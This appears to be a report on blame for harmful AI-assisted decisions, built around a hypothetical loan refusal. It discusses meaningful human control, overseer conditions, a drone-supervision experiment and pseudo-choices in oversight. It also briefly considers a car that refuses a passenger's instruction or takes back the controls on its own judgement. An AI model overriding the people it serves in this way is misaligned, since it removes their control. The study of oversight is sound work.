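# Human control and due diligence as conditions for blame when a decision made with AI goes wrong

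## When a person can be blamed for a decision made with a machine

A person is normally morally responsible for a harmful decision only if they had some control over what happened and some grasp of what they were doing. Philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition. Artificial intelligence makes both harder to meet. A bank, hospital or army that uses an AI system hands part of a decision to software that its staff may not understand and whose errors they may have little practical chance to catch. When the decision does harm, it can be difficult to say who is at fault, or whether anyone is.

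In a hypothetical case, Ruth, a loan officer, refuses Amir a loan because her bank's scoring system rates him a bad risk. The rating is wrong because the system has merged Amir's credit file with that of someone with the same name who defaulted on two debts. Amir loses the flat he was about to buy and blames Ruth.

Whether he is right to do so depends partly on how much control Ruth had. If the software rejects every application below a fixed score and Ruth only passes on the result, she could not have influenced the outcome, so she fails the control condition. She meets the condition if she could have overridden the score. She may still reply that she did not know the score was wrong, in which case blame also depends on the knowledge condition.

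### Compulsion, ignorance and carelessness

Both conditions appear in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which counts an act as involuntary when it results from compulsion or ignorance. An act is compelled only if its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily at that moment, though no one would choose such an act for its own sake. By this standard, a loan officer who follows the score because her manager dislikes overrides is under pressure but not compelled. Aristotle did allow pardon for people who give in to pressure that no human being could withstand, but a manager's displeasure is hardly that strong.

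For Aristotle, ignorance can excuse a person only if it concerns the particular circumstances of an act, such as what they are doing, to whom, or with what instrument. One of his examples is a person who thinks a pointed spear has a button on its tip. Ruth made this kind of mistake when she took a stranger's debts for Amir's. But Aristotle added the exception that lawmakers punish people for ignorance itself when they are responsible for it, as when they are drunk, or when it comes from carelessness, because people "have the power of taking care".

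The usual modern reference for the two conditions is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The control it requires, called guidance control, means that the act comes from the person's own way of deciding and that this way of deciding is responsive to reasons. The person need not have been able to do otherwise. Tracking and tracing, two later tests of meaningful human control, build on this idea. Meaningful human control is a relation between people and an AI system that is strong enough to make someone fairly responsible for what the system does. For most disputes about AI, a simpler version of the control condition is enough, namely that the person could have influenced the outcome. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) includes Aristotle's exception in both conditions, so a person is not excused if recklessness caused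 their loss of control or negligence caused their ignorance.

### What a person has to know

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems directly blameworthy only if he knew what the button did, understood what was wrong with pressing it, foresaw some harm, and believed he could refrain. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions, but the dispute over foresight matters most for AI. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that John must have foreseen an event of exactly the kind that occurred. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

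Ruth did not know that Amir's file contained another man's defaults, though she may well have known that the system sometimes mixes up files. Users of AI very often know that errors occur but not which output contains one. On the strict view of foresight, that general knowledge is not enough to support blame for the particular harm, but on the looser view it can be.

If she did not know even that much, her ignorance may excuse her. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, report little disagreement that factual ignorance excuses a person when it is not culpable. A person's ignorance is culpable when it results from failing to make an inquiry they were obliged to make. John's ignorance would be culpable if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill.

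Gideon Rosen argues in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999) that morality demands ordinary prudence in finding out the relevant facts, not every precaution a person could take. He describes Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. If the boundary was well marked and Ed paid no attention, he is to blame for the trespass. If he watched for signs and somehow missed them, he is not to blame, even though he could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office before setting out.

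Due diligence means the steps that a reasonable person or organisation in a given role takes to find, prevent and correct foreseeable harm. It is a duty of conduct and does not guarantee the result. Whether "I did not know" is a defence depends on whether the person met this duty. Suppose the bank requires its officers to match the applicant's date of birth against the credit file. If Ruth skipped the check, she can be blamed for not knowing. If she made the check and the error lay deeper in the data, she has an excuse, even though a call to the credit bureau would have exposed the mistake.

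### Whether unwitting negligence deserves blame

Now suppose Ruth forgot to do the check. Most people would still call her negligent and blame her. Rosen and Zimmerman think this judgment would be wrong in most such cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument as follows. Ruth acted from ignorance, so she is to blame for the refusal only if she is to blame for the ignorance. Because people cannot choose their beliefs at will, she can be to blame for her ignorance only through something she did or failed to do earlier, namely skipping the check. But blame for anything requires awareness that it was wrong, and Ruth was not aware that skipping the check was wrong. If she forgot the check because she had ignored a training session, the same question arises about ignoring the session. The regress stops only at what philosophers call an akratic act, one that Ruth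 performed while fully aware that, all things considered, she should not. If there is no such act in her history, she is blameless, and since akratic acts are probably rare and hard to detect, much everyday blame has no basis.

Zimmerman still holds this view, which he defends at length in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*. Robichaud (2025) notes in a review of the book that Zimmerman calls the view "pretty radical". Zimmerman intends it to apply especially to fair punishment, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Perspectives on Ignorance from Moral and Social Philosophy*.

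Most philosophers suspect that the argument is flawed, but they disagree about where. Some accept that blame requires awareness but deny that the awareness must be conscious at the time. Ruth can believe that the check matters without thinking about it that afternoon, much as someone can go to the park partly because their friends gather there without consciously thinking of that reason. Alexander Guerrero requires even less, holding that a person who recognises that an act might well be wrong and does it anyway can deserve blame without being certain that it is wrong.

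In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick argues that people are culpable for ignorance when they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed because of vices such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity. He rejects the requirement that blame trace back to knowing wrongdoing. Neil Levy objects that someone who does not recognise his own arrogance as a vice has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct it, so it is unreasonable to expect him to.

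George Sher and Randolph Clarke go furthest, accepting a "should have known" standard under which a person can be to blame for a wholly unwitting lapse. In Sher's best-known example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute keeps her inside for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She meant no harm and was not aware of taking any risk, but she had the capacity to remember and faced no serious obstacle to doing so. Critics reply that remembering happens to a person rather than being something she does, and Sher gives up the control condition in response. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that the bad outcome misleads people into reading a lack of concern into Alessandra's conduct. Samuel Murray and colleagues have evidence against that explanation. In cases of forgetting, they found that people's judgements mainly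 followed whether the agent had an adequate opportunity to remember.

Such experiments cannot settle the dispute, because Rosen and Zimmerman already grant that ordinary judgement goes against them. But the dispute is narrower for AI than it first appears. Due diligence consists largely of actions, such as reading a warning or comparing two records, and people control these in a way that they may not control noticing and remembering. Warnings and training also make honest ignorance less common. An officer who knows that the system mixes up files, knows that she ought to check, and skips the check to get home early may satisfy even Rosen's test. An officer who simply forgets to check is a harder case. One can reasonably argue that the "should have known" standard applies to her too, because she took on a role that included the check and other people relied on her to do it. A committed sceptic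 will answer that this justifies dismissing her from the job but not blaming her.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In the cases so far, someone could have caught the error. A "responsibility gap" arises when blame seems warranted for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it. The standard source for the term is *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), whose argument has five premises.

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
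2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible while the machine behaves as specified. If it does not, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine alters its own rules in operation, so the manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour in a given situation.
4. Human supervision is often impossible or uneconomic, because the machine has better information than the operator or works too fast.
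5. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It follows that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the elevator had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic. In 2007, Robert Sparrow similarly argued that when an autonomous weapon selects its own target, neither the programmer nor the commanding officer can fairly be held responsible for the killing, and the weapon can't be either, because no one can punish it. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

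The argument depends most on its third premise. Read literally, the premise does not cover a scoring model that a bank trains once and then freezes, although Matthias also argues that neural networks are opaque, and a frozen network can be as opaque as any other. The premise also assumes a strict view of foresight. In a footnote, Matthias considers that a manufacturer might know its machines' error rate, but dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Anyone who accepts the looser view of foresight should disagree, because a firm that knows how often its product fails, and whom the failures hurt, can act on that knowledge. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers. That blame is for the decision to sell, not for what the elevator did, and whether it fills the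 responsibility gap matters most when an AI agent acts alone.

### Blameworthiness, liability and answerability

Matthias mostly does not distinguish moral from legal responsibility. This makes the responsibility gap look like one large problem, when "Who is responsible?" can be a question about fault, compensation, or explanation.

A person is blameworthy when they are a fitting target of blame because they were at fault. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without fault. Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that software developers be strictly liable for their products, as makers of hazardous materials can be even when they have done nothing wrong. Under such a rule, Amir could recover his losses from the firm that built the scoring system without proving that anyone there was careless, and even if no one was to blame.

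Being answerable for an outcome means being open to a demand to explain and justify it, whether or not one is to blame. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) draws on Maximilian Kiener's account, on which a person is answerable for an outcome if they helped cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own is not blameworthy, but he owes the family an explanation and an apology because drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that no one could have expected behind it owes neither. Ruth is like the lorry driver because, even if she made every check, she took part in refusing Amir, and her job obliges her to treat applicants correctly. She owes him a fuller explanation than "The system gave you a low score."

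### Many hands and automation bias

Others besides Ruth could also be blamed. The designer is the person or firm that builds and supplies an AI system (the "provider" in European Union law). The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, here the bank. The user is the individual who makes or supervises a decision with the system's help. In Amir's case, an engineer at the designer wrote a loose rule for matching names, a manager at the bank gave each officer forty files a day, and Ruth clicked "refuse".

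Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to assign any of them a definite share of the blame. Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, points out that the difficulty remains even when several people meet both conditions to some degree. This differs from Matthias's problem, in which no one meets them. Goetze proposes that developers and deployers should take responsibility for a system's errors much as parents do for a child's behaviour, by explaining, apologising and repairing. This would ensure that someone answers for the errors, but it would not show who was at fault.

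The user's share of the blame is especially hard to judge because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checks. A loan officer who has seen the score prove right several hundred times will look less closely at the next one, even though she still has the formal power to override it. Habli and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for clinicians, and it applies equally to loan officers. Either the user forms her own opinion each time, in which case the system adds little, or she accepts its advice blindly, which weakens both her control and her knowledge. Automation bias is a poor excuse for a user who knew about it and had time to check. If the workload left no time to check, the bias counts against the organisation that set the workload, because a deployer can foresee it and plan for it.

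In a working schema based on these pieces, a person is blameworthy for an AI error if they had enough control over the outcome, knew of the risk or would have known of it with due diligence, and have no other excuse. Taking all the care the role required counts as an excuse, because otherwise everyone who knowingly used an imperfect tool would be to blame whenever it failed. The schema follows Sher and Clarke rather than Rosen and Zimmerman, and it does not specify how much control is enough. This report tests it on six cases, ordered roughly from the most direct human control to the least: a lawyer, a doctor, an official, a safety driver, a military commander and the operator of an autonomous agent.

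## Two tests of meaningful control: one for the system, one for the overseer

A person may have some control over a decision but too little to be blamed for it. Ruth, the loan officer who refused Amir because of a faulty score, might have had a working override button but no way to tell which scores were wrong. Philosophers and engineers have proposed two kinds of test for whether control is enough. One applies to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules that produces a decision, and the other to the person who supervises it. The results can differ, because a bank's lending may be under human control even though Ruth has almost none.

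Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the best-known test for whole systems in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it had wide support but no detailed definition. They argue that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee such control. That person may be unable to influence the parts of the process that matter morally, or may lack the information to do more than press a button when a light goes on. Even someone who contributes substantially to the outcome may lack meaningful control if they misjudge what the system can do or cannot respond properly in the circumstances.

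### Treating the machine as part of the decision

The starting point is guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a person act from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. A way of deciding responds to reasons if, across a fairly wide range of circumstances, it lets the person recognise a strong reason and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help may fully accept that he ought to go out, but his way of deciding does not respond to that reason, because his phobia keeps him indoors.

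People take ownership of the way they make decisions by recognizing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose the method knowing what it was. A victim of brainwashing, however, did not choose the way they now make decisions.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to include machines, drawing on philosophers who hold that human thinking can include tools outside the body. If Ruth and the scoring software decide loan applications together, the process that has to respond to reasons includes the software, the credit files and the bank's rules as well as Ruth. Responsiveness to reasons becomes a condition called tracking, and ownership becomes one called tracing.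 A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets both.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different.

The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final, just as Federer is about to beat Nadal. While she is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. She returns, sees Federer serving for the match in the replay, and turns off the television convinced that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she did not know that he had won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. For Nozick, a belief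 counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, so that the person would not hold it if it were false.

Machines can also be right for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier separates wolves from huskies without error until someone notices that it goes by the snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs contained. Shown a husky in the snow, it would answer "wolf". For Amir's bank, tracking the facts about debt requires two things:

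- If an applicant had defaulted, the software would classify him as a defaulter.
- If he had not defaulted, the software would not classify him as one.

Amir's case violates the second requirement. If the other man with his name had applied, the software would have refused him and the bank would have counted the refusal as a success, but the software would have been no more reliable.

Besides tracking the facts, the system must follow people's reasons for acting on them. If the bank decided that ten-year-old debts should no longer count against anyone, a system that tracks the bank's reasons would stop counting them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only reasonable reliability, with a threshold that someone must set for each use, and they accept that systems which work with probabilities can reach it. The reasons may belong to designers or legislators rather than the person at the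 controls, so a car that will not exceed the speed limit for an impatient driver can still be under human control.

A firm can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. A city could give automated cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists. Amir's bank could restrict its software to applicants whose date of birth matches the credit file and send the others to a person.

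### Tracing

Moral philosophers already used the word "tracing" for cases in which a person lacks control at the crucial moment but is responsible for lacking it. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With AI, responsibility often traces back to a different person. The tracing condition therefore requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects because of their role.

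An example from aviation shows how this bears on due diligence. Pilots normally defer to an airliner's collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot ought to find out beforehand whether the equipment will let him do what he may have to do. If he could have checked but did not, and is then locked into a course that ends in a collision, his responsibility traces back to his failure to check. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them let him down and he was not at fault, the responsibility traces to that person instead. Designers must not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

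In practice, then, due diligence often decides whether a person can plead lack of control.

### How one condition can hold without the other

Suppose the bank repairs the faulty rule for matching names. The software now finds real defaults, ignores other people's, and adjusts when lending policy changes. Its engineers know it still makes mistakes about people who have recently changed their surname, but they assume the bank will answer for individual refusals. The bank's managers accept that responsibility, but a short sales presentation has convinced them that the software no longer confuses anyone. Tracking holds because the software responds to the right reasons in a sufficient range of cases, but tracing fails because nobody both understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for its errors.

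Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do, and conclude that this arguably leaves a responsibility gap. That conclusion may not hold in the bank's case. If the managers could have learned of the surname problem by asking one question, they were arguably in a position to understand the system, and their ignorance is culpable. There is a gap only if they could not have learned of the problem through reasonable inquiry.

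The tests give different results if the software is as it was when Amir applied but there is also a manager called Helen. She has read a test report showing that the software often reads the wrong person's debts when an applicant has a common name, and she knows that customers will rightly blame her for mistaken refusals, so tracing holds. Tracking fails because she wants the software to turn away people who have not repaid their debts, but it would have turned Amir away whatever his history. The system is therefore not under meaningful human control, even though Amir can rightly blame Helen.

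The result changes if Helen does not care about mistaken refusals because they cost the bank so little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who gains an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that tracking is satisfied because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They say explicitly that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. By the same logic, Helen's indifference would bring the software back under control. This is less strange if the purpose of the concept is to find a responsible person.

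### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for wanting a system to do something, and the reasons can conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed in 2020 that designers arrange these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. In their example, which Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes, an automated car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway. She also wants to get home, go to bed early, and do well at work the next day. Her intention to steer right is a proximal reason, which tends to be simple and close in time to the action. Her plan to get home safely is more distal.

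They also suggest a simple rule for conflicts. The system should act on a proximal reason only if doing so does not conflict with a more distal one. If several proximal reasons pass this test, it should act on the most proximal. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their example. Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive manually, so the car hands her the controls. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction, and she is not slowing down for it. Because her wish to drive now conflicts with her more distal interest in safety, the car takes the controls back.

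In Ruth's office, the most proximal reason might be her wish to finish a file before lunch. The bank's aim of lending to people who will repay is more distal, and so is society's interest in the fair treatment of applicants. Software that lets her skip the identity check follows her immediate wish. If it kept the "refuse" button locked until she had compared the birth dates, it would follow the more distal reasons instead. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave open which distal reasons a system should follow, because reasonable people may disagree.

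### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are hard to build into a product because an engineer cannot easily tell from the definitions whose reasons matter or how a machine should detect them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues therefore derived four more concrete properties in *Meaningful human control* (2021), which they illustrate with an automated car and a hiring system. In the hiring case, applicants record video answers, and software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicant gets an explanation of the score.

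1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain. Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can operate. Designers should also specify what the system ought and ought not to do, much as people understand that a hammer can injure someone but is for driving nails.
2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. A car becomes dangerous when the driver believes that the software is in control while the software is treating the driver as in control. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software need a common understanding of a word like "teamwork".
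3. People have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After a harmful result, investigators should readily be able to find the decisions that led to it.

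The property concerning ability and authority matters most for blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from work by Frank Flemisch and others on human–machine systems, and it amounts to an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and they should have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, tools, information and time. A car that warns its driver at the last second reduces her ability to steer to safety, though she keeps full authority over the wheel. An employer who sees the software's assessments only after selection has finished has no control over the selection process. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on recommendations has more authority than ability.

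Ruth has the authority to override any score, but if the bank gives her forty files a day and no access to the underlying credit records, she may not have the ability to use that authority well. On this principle, her share of responsibility should shrink, and more should go to whoever decided on the workload and the access. But taken literally, the principle would reward people for staying incompetent, since a manager who skipped every training session would have little ability and therefore little responsibility. Tracing closes this loophole by basing her responsibility on her earlier choice to miss the sessions.

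Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reached the four properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, designers and philosophers. They did not measure whether systems with these properties cause less harm or make blame easier to assign. They acknowledge that the explicit links they require may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. For example, an organisation can have a responsible and well-informed person in charge and still fail to document which decision led to which result.

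### Whose reasons count

Veluwenkamp argues that the ambiguity of the word "reason" causes trouble for tracking. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acts, usually some combination of belief and desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If she is wrong, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

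Much of the literature on meaningful human control describes tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's explain why someone with an irresistible addiction is not in control of taking drugs. The addict has motivating reasons, including an overwhelming desire, and acts on them every time, but he cannot respond to the good reasons he has to stop. If tracking is supposed to be plausible because it resembles these theories, then like them it must concern good reasons.

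This reading would reverse the verdict on the commander who uses an unlawful weapon. Tracking fails because the weapon responds to what he wants but not to what he has good reason to do. He is still plainly to blame, so a person can be fully blameworthy for what a system does even when the system is not under meaningful human control.

Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking normative reasons cannot show who is responsible if a certain family of moral theories is true. Classical utilitarians hold that everyone has the same moral reasons, namely to bring about the most happiness. If a fact is a reason for the operator of a car to brake, it is equally a reason for the car's designer to want it to brake. So even when the car responds perfectly to that reason, its behaviour does not point to the operator rather than the designer. A supporter of the tracking condition can reply in three ways:

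- deny that all moral reasons are shared in this way, which means rejecting many versions of consequentialism;
- return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, and find some other justification for the theory;
- stop using tracking to assign responsibility, and leave that job to tracing.

Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing to identify who must answer for a system's failures, and for questions of blame this seems right. Tracking then shows whether the system does what there is good reason for it to do. This gives the correct result in Helen's case, since the software was defective, and she knew about the defect and was responsible for using the software.

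However, restricting a system to good reasons could make it refuse instructions when refusing seems wrong. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. An explicit moral operating domain could deal with this by specifying that the car should ignore a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. Someone still has to set such limits, and that decision is open to moral criticism.

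### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski argues that even after a system has collected the relevant reasons, they often do not favour one action, as tracking seems to presuppose they will. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and usually it does not. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is widespread.

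None of the proposals for tracking deals with choices that reasons fail to decide. Normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle a choice between two careers. A moral operating domain narrows the set of reasons a system considers, but those that remain may still be inconclusive. The scale of proximal and distal reasons could produce an answer if every reason had a number, but there may be no common unit for measuring them. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Software could assign weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate a "best" punishment, but the precision of those weights would be made up.

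Tracing has a related problem, because people often try to achieve it by having the system explain itself. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and the doctor asks why. If the system cites the first patient's age, that is a reason to give him the organ, but it doesn't explain why he should be preferred to the second patient, who may have had other factors in her favour. The doctor then has no explanation of that preference to give the second patient's family.

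Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but mentions several possibilities. A designer could pick one acceptable definition of the goal and apply it consistently. Ruth Chang holds that a person facing such a choice can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it, which might suggest leaving these choices to people. Others would have the system make no recommendation, but it would then be of little use if such cases are common.

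The problem is less serious for blame than for explanation. If the reasons permit giving the organ to either patient, the doctor does nothing wrong by choosing one, so there is nothing to blame her for. Kozlovski himself allows that, when the question is blame, it may be enough to show that the decision did not rest on bad reasons. A defender of tracking could similarly require only that the system stay within the acceptable options and change course when a reason rules one out. But the doctor would still owe the second patient's family an explanation of the choice, and the objection still applies there. Amir's case does not raise the problem, because there was no good reason to count a stranger's debts against him.

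### What an overseer needs

A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions because of someone far from the decision, such as Helen, so meeting them doesn't settle whether Ruth, who made the decision, can be blamed for it. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed conditions for the individual overseer in 2024. To supervise an AI system effectively, a person needs causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access to the relevant aspects of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

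Ruth has causal power if her override changes the outcome, and epistemic access if she can see enough of the credit file to recognise an error. She also needs to be able to act on her own judgement, which may be hard after thirty-nine files, and to want to catch mistakes rather than just finish the files.

Causal power and epistemic access correspond closely to the control and knowledge conditions for blame. The other two conditions in Sterz's test, self-control and the right intentions, affect blame in different ways. Exhaustion that Ruth could not avoid reduces her self-control and may excuse her. Wrong intentions make her equally ineffective as an overseer, but they give Amir more reason to blame her. An overseer can therefore be blameworthy because she fails Sterz's test.

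The conditions are fairly abstract. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns them into questions that an organisation can answer about its own staff. The framework came from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, and was partly a response to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention.

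Monitoring is a problem of signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and must decide when the evidence is strong enough to act. This can fail in three ways. The cue may be unavailable, as when Ruth's screen shows only the score and not the birth date on the credit file. She may miss an available cue because the display is cluttered or she is tired. Or she may notice the cue and misread it, for instance by taking the different birth date for a typing error.

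To intervene, a person needs authority, relevant skills, a correct understanding of the situation, and the willingness to act. The intervention itself must be available, address the risk, and not take too much time, effort or money. An override that takes Ruth twenty minutes and requires a written justification is formally available, but she can hardly use it on many files a day.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that one person watching individual outputs is often not enough. They distinguish this real-time oversight from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, specialists look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Ruth might never realise that the software mixes up people who have common names, while an analyst with six months of complaints could see it in an afternoon. When AI agents act too fast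 or in ways too complex for real-time supervision, people may have to set limits in advance.

Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These were exercises on paper, so they show that the framework can expose a badly designed job, but not that it prevents harm. They also acknowledge that people are poor at long periods of passive watching, that explanations do not guarantee understanding, and that reliance on AI can erode the expertise overseers need. An organisation that ignores these limits creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do so.

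### The drone experiment

Organisations can make an overseer's job easier by removing dangerous options, but this also reduces her control. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how such restrictions affect people's sense of responsibility. They analysed data from 274 of the 280 people they recruited online. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten incidents, such as bad weather or a broken camera.

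Every incident began with a video of the drone's flight. After thirty seconds an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could choose from all six actions, or from four, two or one. In the first nine rounds the selectable actions always included the correct one. In the tenth round every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

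Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups, who could choose from two, four or six. The single-action group also made the most accurate and fastest decisions. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed.

The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants on a measure and checks whether the ranks differ by group. Dividing the test's result, H, by one less than the number of participants gives a rough measure of effect size, the share of the variation in ranks associated with group membership.

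| Measure | H | Share of variation in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy, first nine rounds | 128.88 | 47% |
| Participant's own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused or been able to prevent the crash | 58.58 | 21% |
| Decision time | 28.79 | 11% |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

The effect on participants' sense of their own responsibility was large. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper is inconsistent about the system's responsibility. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a small difference between the groups with one and six actions. Either way, there is little sign that participants who felt less responsible shifted the blame to someone else.

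The accuracy result follows largely from the design, so it is less impressive than it looks. When participants can select only the correct action, they can go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. Cutting the options from six to two is a more informative comparison, and it did not significantly improve accuracy. In this task, restrictions helped only when they left participants only one option, and Faas and colleagues reasonably ask whether requiring human oversight has any point in that situation.

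They also point out that their participants were not drone experts and faced no real consequences, and that their questions did not cover the organisation that deploys the drone. That omission matters because the deployer usually decides how many options an overseer gets. Another weakness is that "responsible" in the main question could mean blameworthy, answerable or just causally involved.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

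Participants rated their responsibility for the crash in the tenth round. Some had six options and others had one, but every option led to a crash, so none of them could have prevented it. Under the control condition for blame, nobody in the experiment was to blame. Yet participants with six options felt considerably more responsible than those with one.

Their reaction was understandable, since they did not know that the last round was unwinnable. But it shows that people feel responsible when they seem to have a choice, even if they have no actual control. People can also be responsible without feeling it. The engineers who assumed that the bank would answer for their software's errors may have felt no responsibility, but that does not excuse them if they knew about a serious flaw and told no one.

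Feeling responsible still matters in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system may not be under meaningful control if the people in charge do not regard its actions as their own, and Gaube and colleagues list perceived responsibility as one of the things that make an overseer willing to step in. An overseer who feels that nothing depends on her is less likely to look closely. The drone experiment is therefore useful evidence about motivation, though not about who deserves blame.

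An organisation could also exploit the gap between the two. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which look like decisions but give the overseer no real influence over the result. The option to reject every action was probably a pseudo-choice, because it could not save the drone. Participants used it in only 50 of 2,800 decisions according to the counts for the four groups, although the paper elsewhere gives 44. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight based on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor a basis for moral responsibility, and that it should not satisfy legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act.

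Whether a choice is real depends on whether the overseer can tell the options apart and whether choosing differently would change what happens, so counting the options will not reveal a pseudo-choice. Faas and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to hold the human responsible if an AI system left one suitable action and one unsuitable one. People in their two-action group may have been close to that position, yet they felt about as responsible as people with six options. Suppose Ruth's screen offered her only "refuse" and "refuse and invite to reapply". She might well feel that she had decided Amir's case, but she could not have given him the loan.

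## What designers, deployers and users must do: the EU AI Act and product liability

Before Ruth opened Amir's file, the firm that built the scoring software had decided what her screen would show, and the bank had decided how many files she would handle that day. Both decisions limited what she could do for him. The question of proper care therefore applies to the firm as designer and the bank as deployer, as well as to Ruth as user.

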